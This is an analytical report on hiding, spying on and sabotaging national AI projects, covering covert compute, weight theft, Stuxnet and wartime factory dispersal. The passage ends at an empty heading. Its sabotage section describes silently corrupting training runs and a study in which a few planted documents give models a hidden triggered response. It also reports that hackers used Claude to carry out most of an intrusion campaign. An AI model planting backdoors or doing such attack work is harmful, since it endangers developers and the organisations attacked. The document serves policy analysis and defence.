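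Even friendly outsiders often don't know who uses an AI campus's computers. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the site's power and computing capacity and identifies the likely chip models, but labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". AI companies rent much of their compute from cloud providers, and the contracts for particular sites are often secret.

A rival with access to measurements from the local grid might be able to tell when a campus is training an AI model. The chips in a large training run work in step, so a site's electricity use can change by tens of megawatts almost instantly when they all pause or restart. Electricity use is smoother when chips are answering users' requests. The operator can blur the difference with batteries or by giving idle chips pointless work, as some already do to protect the grid. The pattern also would not reveal whether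 the model was intended for customer service or weapons design.

The size of a campus is also a poor guide to how good its models are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had needed much less infrastructure than leading American ones, and senior American officials said they were surprised. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argues from this case that chips and data centers may be unreliable measures of progress, which would make it hard for rivals to know when to carry out a threat of sabotage.

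Company records and published claims can fill part of the gap. The intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, investigated an underwater AI data center off the Chinese island of Hainan (Washington Times, 2025). They identified the companies behind it, several of them under American sanctions, and reported that it supported DeepSeek-based assistants handling about 7,000 conversations a second. But Chinese media had publicized the project, so the case doesn't show that outsiders could have learned as much about a secret one.

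### How weak signs add up

An intelligence service can find a hidden campus by combining several weak signs, even if none is conclusive. Suppose a country has 100 large industrial sites that could conceal an AI campus, and exactly one of them does. Each of the six signs shows up at 80 percent of hidden campuses and 20 percent of other sites. Each sign found at a site then multiplies the odds that it is the hidden campus by four, and each sign looked for but not found divides those odds by four.

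At one site, the analysts find suspicious construction, heat, power lines, chip deliveries and hiring, but no leaks. Each of the five signs present multiplies the odds of a hidden project by 4, and the absent one divides them by 4, so the odds rise 256-fold, from 1:99 to 256:99. That is a probability of 72 percent. No single sign would have raised it above 4 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if the signs are independent. Construction, heat and power lines probably aren't, since anyone who builds an aluminum smelter produces all three together. If the analysts count those three as one sign, they have three signs present and one absent, and the odds rise only to 16 to 99, a probability of 14 percent. An analyst who treated all the signs as independent would be fairly sure of something that was probably false, and might advise a government to act on it.

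A project is also easier to hide when the signs that could expose it tend to fail together. If each of the six signs had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing the project, the chance that at least one would do so is 88 percent. If a single cover story would defeat either all six or none, the chance is only 30 percent. A state could use this kind of cover story by presenting its campus as a commercial cloud business, which would explain the buildings, the power contracts and the chip orders.

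### Models of covert projects

The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, roughly estimated the largest undeclared nuclear stockpile or production program that might go undetected. Some AI researchers have now made similar estimates for compute.

The most detailed estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published a scenario in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and inspect each other's data centers. According to a discussion under the group's follow-up post, *Plan A*, its main estimate is that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance of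 later detection.

Running 1.5 million H100-equivalents in secret would mean hiding a lot of hardware. Google's Omaha site holds an estimated 199,000 on 237 megawatts, and Epoch projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in 2028. At the site's current power use per H100-equivalent, 1.5 million would need about 1.8 gigawatts, and at the 2028 level about 650 megawatts. China would need either a very large campus or dozens of small sites. American analysts might well suspect such a project, but the estimate allows for suspicion that falls short of unambiguous evidence.

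The group expects such a project to progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, reports that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The group calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That figure depends heavily on how much AI research slows when researchers have fewer chips. The group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes a period of very rapid AI progress six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, or 12 to 64 times slower using the ends of that interval. The group writes that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially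 uncertain.

These estimates apply to a world with a treaty, inspectors and full access to sales records. Without them, a state could hide more chips but would have less reason to, because nobody would have forbidden the project. It could secretly run its most sensitive work in a known data center. Verification researchers treat this as a separate problem. Checking that known data centers are doing what their owners declare requires a government to let foreign inspectors or monitoring devices inside.

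### What the United States and China could each hide

China is better able to keep a project secret and has fewer chips to hide. Its government controls the press, can withhold permits and company records, and can order firms to cooperate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, requiring sellers to check who their buyers are. But Chinese secrecy hasn't kept large campuses hidden. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 report estimating that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the AI compute of the world's largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

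The shortage of chips would probably constrain a secret Chinese project more than satellite surveillance would. Huawei's output depends on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need and that China can barely make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. A national project that took half a million good chips would leave other Chinese developers visibly short of them. But a project that used only Huawei's chips would leave no trace in Nvidia's records, and American analysts would have to estimate its size from the memory and machinery that China imports.

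The United States has plenty of chips to hide but a poor record of keeping them secret. Listed companies report their spending to investors, local governments publish permits, and journalists cover nearly every large site, so China can learn most of what it wants to know about American construction from public sources. However, a secret project might need only a small share of one company's chips. Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, so diverting 1 percent of the world total would take only about 4 percent of its chips.

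If the US government wanted to keep the project secret, it could rent data halls in several commercial campuses whose size and location China already knows, and move selected staff into restricted areas there. It would therefore have little reason to build a hidden campus. Satellite images would show no change, so Chinese intelligence would need access to someone who worked on the project, or to its machines, to discover it.

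## Is one project harder to spy on than several?

A merged project would probably have better security than the companies it replaced, but it would also attract more determined spies, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Merging would help most against criminals and weaker states. Against a great power, whether it would help depends on how much harder that power would try and on whether the government could have protected several companies equally well.

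### The case for merging and the replies

In their Forethought note on a single Western project, Davidson and Hadshar argue that merging AI projects would make model weights harder to steal if nothing else changed. Part of the attack surface, meaning all the points where an adversary could get in, grows with the number of projects because each company has its own security systems and models to protect. A merged project would have fewer of both, and it could also expect more money and official protection.

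But they think a rival alarmed by the merger may attack harder and sooner, leaving the project less time to build its defenses. They also expect part of the attack surface to grow with staff and buildings, however many projects there are. In a discussion of the note on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, a co-author apparently gave the example of a government merging three laboratories of 100 employees each into one project and expanding it to 1,000. The new project has one security system instead of three, but more than three times as many people a spy could recruit.

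Davidson and Hadshar leave open whether merging would reduce theft overall, but they think the effect would differ between thieves. Stronger defenses would shut out many less capable thieves, whereas China is among the most capable and would have an extra motive to steal. The two therefore expect merging to do more to stop dangerous models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them.

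Several commenters thought this underrated the case for merging. One argued that a group of projects is only as secure as its weakest member, and that more projects also mean more people who could leak secrets or be spies. Another pointed out that companies differ in how much they care about security, so a thief can target the laxest. Someone who appeared to be one of the authors replied that each project only has to be secure enough, and estimated that the US government could protect two to five projects against most state hackers.

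The reply gave no evidence for that number, and the note concedes that its authors aren't security experts. Both arrangements have failed in the past. The American government sets security rules for thousands of competing defense contractors, and Chinese hackers still obtained design data on the F-35 fighter from some of them. The National Security Agency is a single, heavily guarded agency, but one contractor, Edward Snowden, took a huge number of its secret documents in 2013.

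One commenter also objected that projects should be compared when their models are equally capable, since a model of a given power is worth the same to a thief whoever owns it. On that view, merging improves the defenses and leaves the incentive to steal unchanged, although the danger may come sooner. A reply defending the paper argued that the merger itself would persuade China that AI matters above all else and that the United States is out to dominate. The commenter accepted that this was plausible, but noted that a government might merge its projects to make the technology safe.

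The objection that a merger would attract rivals' attention was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because American technology companies now spend so much on computing that rivals will notice anyway. China would still learn from a merger that the US government had taken charge.

### Where the answer flips

One commenter used invented numbers to show how several projects could be easier to steal from than one. Suppose a thief has a 50 percent chance of success against a single project. With three projects, the thief has to divide the effort, and the chance falls to 33 percent for each. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. But if dividing the effort cut the chance for each project below about 21 percent, three projects would be safer than one.

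A second example, also with invented numbers, separates how good the defense is from how hard the attacker tries. A hostile intelligence service makes six serious attempts a year against three companies, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of stealing a frontier model's weights. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 47 percent. The government then merges the companies, and its protection halves each attempt's chance of success.

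| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance per attempt | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies, ordinary security | 6 | 10% | 47% |
| One project, same attacker | 6 | 5% | 26% |
| One project, attacker tries twice as often | 12 | 5% | 46% |
| One project, attacker tries three times as often | 18 | 5% | 60% |
| Three companies, all with government protection | 6 | 5% | 26% |
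| Three companies, one with poor security that draws every attempt | 6 | 20% | 74% |

Merging helps here if the attacker makes 12 attempts or fewer, and hurts beyond that. If government protection cut the chance of success per attempt to 1 percent, the attacker would need 63 attempts to cancel the benefit. The fifth and sixth cases show how much the least secure company matters. Three companies with uniformly good security do as well as one project and give the attacker less reason to try harder, but a single careless company can make them by far the worst choice.

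The calculation leaves out two things. First, repeated attempts against the same defenses are not really independent, because if five have failed, the sixth probably will too. Extra attempts against a single project therefore add less risk than the table shows, which favors merging. Second, a thief who robs a merged project gets the country's best model and perhaps all its pooled methods, instead of one company's model. If that theft did twice as much harm, the merged project would be slightly worse even with no extra attempts, since 2 × 26 is more than 47.

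### What security against a state demands

Most of this debate uses a scale proposed by RAND (2024), an American research organization. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attacker a system at each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
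| 3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders with access of their own | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Level 5, the highest level, is defined more tentatively than level 4. A level 4 system can "likely" thwart most standard state operations, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones.

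According to RAND, the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, so they have the capacity to target five separate AI companies. A state carries out only a handful of level 5 operations, which it reserves for its top priorities. Some of the five companies might not be targeted this way, but a single national project almost certainly would be. Merging could therefore raise the security that a project needs from level 4 to level 5, where the attacker may have up to a hundred times as much money.

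Model weights are easier to protect than ideas. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so guards have a chance to notice a copy leaving, and most employees can use the model without being able to read the file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the RAND scale to the methods that make AI training more efficient. An engineer can pass on such a method in a short conversation, and it can be worth a great many chips, because better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

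Twenty experts at a May 2025 workshop rated human intelligence, meaning the recruitment or deception of people, as the most serious threat. The main defense proposed is to divide the secrets into compartments and give each employee access only to what the job requires. At level 2 this is an informal practice. At level 4 encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one. At level 5 nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, researchers need a government security clearance or something like it, and the project restricts their travel and may house them on site.

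Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that dividing researchers into sealed compartments is especially hard in AI, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas. Compartments also weaken the case for merging projects, because researchers would go back to repeating one another's experiments. The experts disagreed about how much of the physical protection is worth its cost, with those from traditional cybersecurity more skeptical than those from the intelligence agencies.

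### How far the laboratories have got

Public evidence suggests that AI companies are well short of level 5. RAND notes that by 2024 at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had permanently leaked, citing models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither leak required a sophisticated attack. Meta had sent its weights to researchers who applied for them, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer. The leaks depended on how many people outside each company had a copy.

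Companies keep their security arrangements private, so outsiders have only limited evidence. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, said that some developers still stored weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming rarer. RAND's benchmark for level 2 already forbids this. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are more optimistic and think most frontier developers may already have the measures for the lowest levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it claimed protection against most criminal groups, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that target it specifically.

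Level 5 is still at the planning stage. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a set of requirements for data centers, appeared in May 2026. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, researchers behind the RAND scale called for a national sprint to reach Level 5. Some of the work, such as building isolated facilities and vetting staff, takes years and may require government help. If a government announced a merger before starting on this work, the project would become a top-priority target for spies while it still had a commercial company's defenses.

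### The spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the original model for a national AI project, had strict compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Soviet intelligence still had at least four sources inside, and the authorities caught none of them during the war.

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, came to America with the British scientists. He worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the method of detonating the plutonium bomb, and gave his courier a detailed description of the weapon a month before its first test.
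- Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he volunteered information about implosion. He never faced charges.
- David Greenglass, an Army machinist from New York, made parts for the explosive lenses that compress the bomb's core, and passed on sketches of them.
- George Koval, born in Iowa and trained by Soviet military intelligence, monitored radiation at the Oak Ridge uranium plants. He later worked at a site in Ohio that produced polonium for the bomb's trigger.

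The compartments did limit the damage, because a spy who recruited a worker at random would have gained very little. Greenglass knew his own parts well but understood little of the physics, and his sketches were crude. There is no sign that Germany or Japan obtained the design.

Compartments couldn't stop spies whose jobs put them at the center of the work or took them from one compartment to another. Fuchs knew the secret of implosion because he had helped to calculate it. Koval could enter many buildings because he had to check them for radiation. Los Alamos also let its scientists discuss the whole bomb among themselves, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that they would solve problems faster that way. Fuchs attended those discussions.

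Merging projects can bring in spies. When Britain joined its bomb program to the American one in 1943, the Americans accepted British assurances about the scientists it sent, including Fuchs, who had been spying since 1941. A government that merged several AI companies would similarly take in any spies already working at them, and might give those spies access to the other companies' secrets.

The Soviets could also check Fuchs's reports against Hall's, because both described the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied the American plutonium weapon. Historians often estimate that espionage saved only one to two years, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build its own reactors. Stolen model weights would save a thief more time, because the copied model is already finished.

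### Linwei Ding and other recent thefts

One engineer with ordinary access committed the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages covered Google's own AI chips, its network hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. During the same period, Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

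Ding's deception was simple. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's identity card several times to make it look as though Ding was at the office while he was in China. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former defense official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases show similar behavior, but "not quite as blatantly". A more careful thief might have escaped notice, so known cases probably understate how skilled such thieves can be.

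A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at the trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government. The trade secret convictions stood, and on September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay Google more than $189,000 in restitution.

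The case is therefore good evidence about insiders but weak evidence about Chinese state espionage. It also shows that the law may be a weak deterrent. Ding faced up to ten years for each trade secret count, but a state could easily compensate an agent for a sentence as short as his.

Other thefts have no known link to a foreign government. In 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into an internal OpenAI forum the year before and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying its secrets as he prepared to move to OpenAI. Merging the companies would remove the motive for thefts between them, but those thefts help a rival state only if it can get the secrets more easily from the new holder than from the old one.

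### Staff from rival states

Many of the researchers a Western project would want to hire come from China, the country it would most fear. The think tank MacroPolo found that, among researchers at American institutions with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. A degree doesn't show where someone's loyalty lies, but China's government can use family members there to pressure someone who has no wish to spy.

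A ban on foreign-born staff would keep out valuable scientists and miss many spies. Three of the four Manhattan Project spies described above were born in the United States. Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor for the project in 1942, was a citizen of Italy, which was then at war with the United States. If Groves had excluded everyone born in an enemy country, he would have kept out Fuchs but lost Fermi and Hans Bethe, the German-born head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

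Vetting people individually is fairer, but when spies are rare it can reject many honest people and still miss a spy. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a project has 1,000 staff, two of them spies, and that vetting has an 80 percent chance of catching each spy and wrongly rejects 5 percent of honest people. It would turn away about 50 honest researchers and still leave a 36 percent chance that at least one spy remained. Stricter vetting would lower that chance but reject more honest people.

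Mistaken suspicion can do lasting harm. The FBI watched Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology expert, for two years after he refused its request to spy for the United States. He then went on trial for fraud and false statements, and a judge acquitted him, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The case was part of the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that the Biden administration ended in 2022.

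These drawbacks would be greater for a single project. If several companies compete, a researcher who fails the vetting at one can work at another, or on less sensitive models. If a national project absorbed all the companies, that researcher would have no other frontier employer in the country, and a rival state would want to recruit them. Something similar happened to Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had advised the American military during the Second World War. He lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. Five years later the United States let him leave for China, where he led the development of its first ballistic missiles.

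## Could a rival sabotage a project without bombing it?

A rival could probably delay an AI project by weeks or months through covert sabotage, but the best-documented precedent gives little reason to think sabotage could stop one for years. Measures that keep out spies would also keep out many saboteurs.

### Why states prefer it

*Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) defines sabotage as turning friction into a weapon, where friction means the faults, delays and quarrels that every organization has. The saboteur makes these worse from inside the system, so the damage can pass for ordinary failure, and staff may start to doubt one another's competence or loyalty.

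Covert sabotage suits a government that wants to delay a rival without a public confrontation. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) recounts how Vice President Dick Cheney pressed for air strikes on Iran's nuclear program, while Defense Secretary Robert Gates warned against a third war in a Muslim country. President George W. Bush wanted an option between bombing and doing nothing, and chose a cyber operation.

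Blame is also hard to prove. A 2023 British law makes sabotage a specific crime, but only if someone commits it for a foreign state or in its interests. Rovner and colleagues expect prosecutors to struggle to prove this after an unexplained fire or malfunction.

A rival could sabotage a project through insiders, suppliers, computer networks, or the utilities that provide power and cooling. Utilities are the hardest to attack quietly. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the outage was immediately obvious, and the power companies restored supply within hours.

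### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

Stuxnet, malicious software that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the control systems at Iran's Natanz plant, where fragile, fast-spinning centrifuges enriched uranium. Centrifuges failed while the monitoring instruments showed nothing wrong. Vićić and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 20 percent may have failed, when engineers would have expected up to 10 percent. Managers shut down blocks of machines and fired scientists. A participant in the operation later said that the failures were meant to make the Iranians "feel they were stupid". Security researchers in Belarus discovered the software in 2010, after it had spread to computers outside Iran.

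In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) made the most cited estimate of Stuxnet's damage. They used inspectors' reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to calculate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials close to the agency told them that up to 10 percent of the machines could break in a normal year, or about 220 every three months. If the 1,000 broke within three months, the losses were more than four times the normal rate.

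Something unusual evidently happened, but the inspectors counted machines and could not see why they broke. Albright and colleagues considered whether a bad batch of parts was to blame, but that would not explain why the machines ran for months before failing. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack. Iran's nuclear chief said his staff had caught the virus before it did harm, but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

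Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program range from no delay to five years or more. The security company Kaspersky Lab gave the longest estimate, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. Vićić and colleagues put the interruption at less than a year. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, saw at best "a temporary slow-down" in the enrichment rate. Barzashka (2013) argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that Stuxnet may have benefited Iran, which became more careful while the world believed its program had stalled.

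The analysts disagree partly because Albright's group counted broken machines, whereas Barzashka looked at the plant's performance, which improved every year. Even Albright's group found that the output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly during the months when many machines were breaking. Between 2008 and 2013, Iran's stockpile grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms. Barzashka accepts that it might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but no record can show how much faster.

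Analysts also disagree about what the attackers wanted. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, which combines analysis of the code with information about the plant's design, argues that the attackers could have caused far more destruction but chose to wear the equipment down slowly to avoid discovery. That would explain the modest damage. A delay of months fits this evidence better than one of years.

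According to the Iran Times, Albright's group thought the loss might matter more later because Iran might have enough special materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 machines. That estimate was too low, since Iran had about 19,000 installed by 2015.

### What Iran learned

Iran first responded by switching machines off, which probably limited the damage, according to *Dawn*'s account of the group's later analysis. In November 2010 the IAEA reported another halt in enrichment at Natanz but gave no cause. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* whether Stuxnet was responsible.

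Iran later became quick to suspect foreign interference. It accused Israel after a fire at Natanz in 2020, and an Iranian parliamentary spokesman suggested that a blackout there in 2021 might have been sabotage. Iran's foreign minister said the country would replace the damaged machines with more advanced ones.

Vićić and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why suspicion of sabotage matters. In the model, a state pursues a project while a rival threatens it with sanctions. The state judges its chance of success from its results, and gives up if the expected gain is less than the cost of the sanctions. Hidden sabotage worsens the results, making the project seem less likely to succeed than it is. The more strongly the state expects sabotage, the less weight it gives to bad results.

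Suppose the sanctions would cost the state 30 percent of what success is worth, and that sabotage halves its apparent chance of success. Without sabotage, the state gives up only if its chance is below 30 percent. Now suppose a rival is sabotaging the project. If the state thinks there is a 10 percent probability of sabotage, it gives up whenever its true chance is below 55 percent. That threshold falls to 40 percent if the state puts the probability at 50 percent, and to 32 percent if it puts it at 90 percent. If the state is certain of sabotage, it corrects for it fully and the threshold returns to 30 percent, so the attacker gains nothing. The attacker still can't easily stop, because a state that kept correcting after the sabotage ended would overestimate its chances and give up only below 15 percent.

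The model probably overstates what a saboteur can achieve, because it keeps the state's suspicion constant however bad the results get. It also leaves out physical damage. Vićić and colleagues suggest that the doubts Stuxnet created helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear agreement. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of sanctions, and they concede that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

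Strategists openly recommend sabotaging AI projects, so a project starting now would expect it from its first day. A rival would find it hard to reproduce the self-doubt that Stuxnet caused, and would have to rely mostly on the delay from the sabotage itself.

### Is a training run a good target?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert attacks on AI training to Stuxnet, and argue that the unpredictable results of training runs would give attackers cover. Large runs are often interrupted. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, on a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia chips. Meta's engineers attributed 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

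But developers have had to become good at recovering. They regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which they can restart. Despite the interruptions, Meta's run spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful work. According to its first report on the Gemini models (2023), Google kept spare copies in the machines' memory, which raised the productive share of training time from 85 percent for earlier models to 97 percent for its largest job.

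Checkpoints limit the damage from sabotage that only causes crashes. As a rough calculation, if saving a checkpoint takes one minute, a restart takes five, and something fails every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 19 minutes, and a run that needs 100 days of computing takes about 115 days. If a saboteur quadrupled the failure rate, the run would take about 147 days. That would delay the project by about a month, but the run would crash every 45 minutes, and engineers would certainly look for the cause.

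Errors that don't stop a training run are more dangerous than ones that do, because every later checkpoint contains them. If corruption begins on day 20 and the engineers find it on day 50, they have to go back to the copy from day 20 and lose 30 days. Such errors already happen by accident. Google expected silent miscalculations by faulty chips to affect Gemini's training every week or two, and its engineers repeated calculations to isolate the bad machines. The same checks would catch some deliberate corruption, as would developers' routine tests of unfinished models.

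In the closest public case, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, but said its commercial models were unaffected and reports of much larger losses were exaggerated. Nothing suggests that a foreign government was involved. If one junior employee could disrupt a team's training, a trained saboteur with wider access could presumably do more.

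A saboteur might also corrupt the model's behavior without disrupting the training run. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, roughly constant number of documents planted in the training data could teach models of very different sizes a hidden response. The response was only gibberish, and the largest model they tested was much smaller than frontier models. A developer who discovered similar tampering late in a project might have to retrain the model, or delay using it for military work until specialists had examined it.

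Even successful sabotage may not delay the project for long. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers can rebuild data centers and move training elsewhere. Moving is much harder for a project with only one campus.

### Shared software, shared suppliers

A merged project would use one set of software, suppliers and administrators, so one compromise could affect all of its work. It would also be easier to audit, because inspectors would have one list of suppliers to vet and one set of records to search. The government could also pay for independent checks that a single company might skip.

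Competing projects can compare results, which could help them notice sabotage. If one company's models kept falling short while its competitors succeeded with similar methods and chips, its managers would have reason to suspect that the science was not the problem. A single national project would have no domestic competitor to compare itself with, so it would be more like Natanz, whose engineers could not easily tell sabotage from their own mistakes.

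Competing companies rely on many of the same suppliers and software. Most buy Nvidia chips, which TSMC manufactures, and many use PyTorch, a free software framework for building AI models. In December 2022 PyTorch's maintainers warned that a malicious package had reached people who installed the framework's daily test versions over five days. The stable version was unaffected. Google is less exposed than most because it designs its own chips and uses its own framework, but TSMC makes those chips too.

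Two incidents outside AI show how far a fault at a supplier can spread. In 2020 investigators found that Russian intelligence had tampered with updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose software manages networks. About 18,000 customers installed the tainted updates, though the White House later said that the hackers went on to compromise only nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

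Shared suppliers weaken the case for having several projects instead of one, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of three companies has a 10 percent chance of serious sabotage in a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three suffer it is 0.1 percent. If 2 percentage points of each company's risk come from a supplier they all use, the chance is just over 2 percent, about twenty times as high. A single project with the same security would have a 10 percent chance of serious sabotage, with no other project to fall back on. Having three companies therefore still helps, but much less than if their risks were independent. To match that 2 percent, a merged project would need auditing good enough to cut its risk by four-fifths.

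### AI as attacker and defender

AI has reduced the human labor that skilled hacking takes. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Some of the login details in Claude's output didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

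The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published stronger evidence in April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the exercise would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result shows what a model can do to a weakly protected system, and a well-guarded AI project is a harder target. Developers have since released stronger models.

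Defenders can use the same models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to technology companies and software maintainers to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. The company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mozilla reported that a single release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws the model had found.

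Finding flaws is now faster than repairing them. When Anthropic announced the program, it said more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities had not been patched. A browser maker can send a fix to its users within days, while the operators of power and cooling systems often run old equipment that they can't easily take offline to update. An AI developer can scan its own code with its best model before any rival has one as good, but it depends on its utilities and suppliers to scan theirs.

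## What did dispersing factories achieve under Second World War bombing?

Dispersal kept Germany's aircraft industry running while bombers damaged most of its large plants. But it reduced output by roughly as much as the bombs did, and the scattered factories came to depend on railways that the Allies then attacked. The Emirates, which may now replace one large AI campus with a network of smaller sites, would face a similar trade-off.

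Most of the evidence comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, an American government team that followed the Allied armies into Germany, collected factory records and questioned ministers, generals and manufacturers. Its roughly 200 reports include the *Summary Report* (1945) and the *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). The production figures come largely from captured German records, but the explanations often come from defeated officials, and the team noticed that these officials were eager to blame one another.

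### Schweinfurt

Ball bearings let machine parts turn with little friction, and Germany could not build aircraft or tanks without them. In 1943 about half its supply came from plants around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. Allied planners hoped that destroying these plants would cripple German arms production.

American bombers first attacked Schweinfurt's bearing plants on August 17, 1943, and in September the plants produced only 35 percent as many bearings as before. A second raid on October 14 again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers that took part. They couldn't sustain such losses and didn't attack the town again for four months.

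The Germans used those months well. Hitler gave a special commissioner full powers over the industry. The commissioner confiscated and rationed all the bearings held by manufacturers, dealers and large users, a surprisingly large number. Designers removed up to 80 percent of the bearings from airframes, though almost none from engines. The raids had destroyed few of the machine tools, so workers could move them elsewhere under an existing plan. Plants that the bombers hadn't hit raised their output.

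The Survey's reports differ on how long the recovery took. The aircraft division thought production was almost normal again in three months, while the summary report puts the return to pre-raid levels in the autumn of 1944, after further raids. The reports agree on the result, and the summary finds no evidence that the raids had "any measurable effect on essential war production."

Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later said that continuous attacks on the bearing industry would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it after four. He knew the stocks as well as anyone, but the campaign the Survey measured was not continuous and had a four-month gap. Dispersal was also only one of several remedies, and the stocks and the redesign probably did more in the first weeks, before the dispersed machines were running.

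### How Germany scattered its aircraft plants

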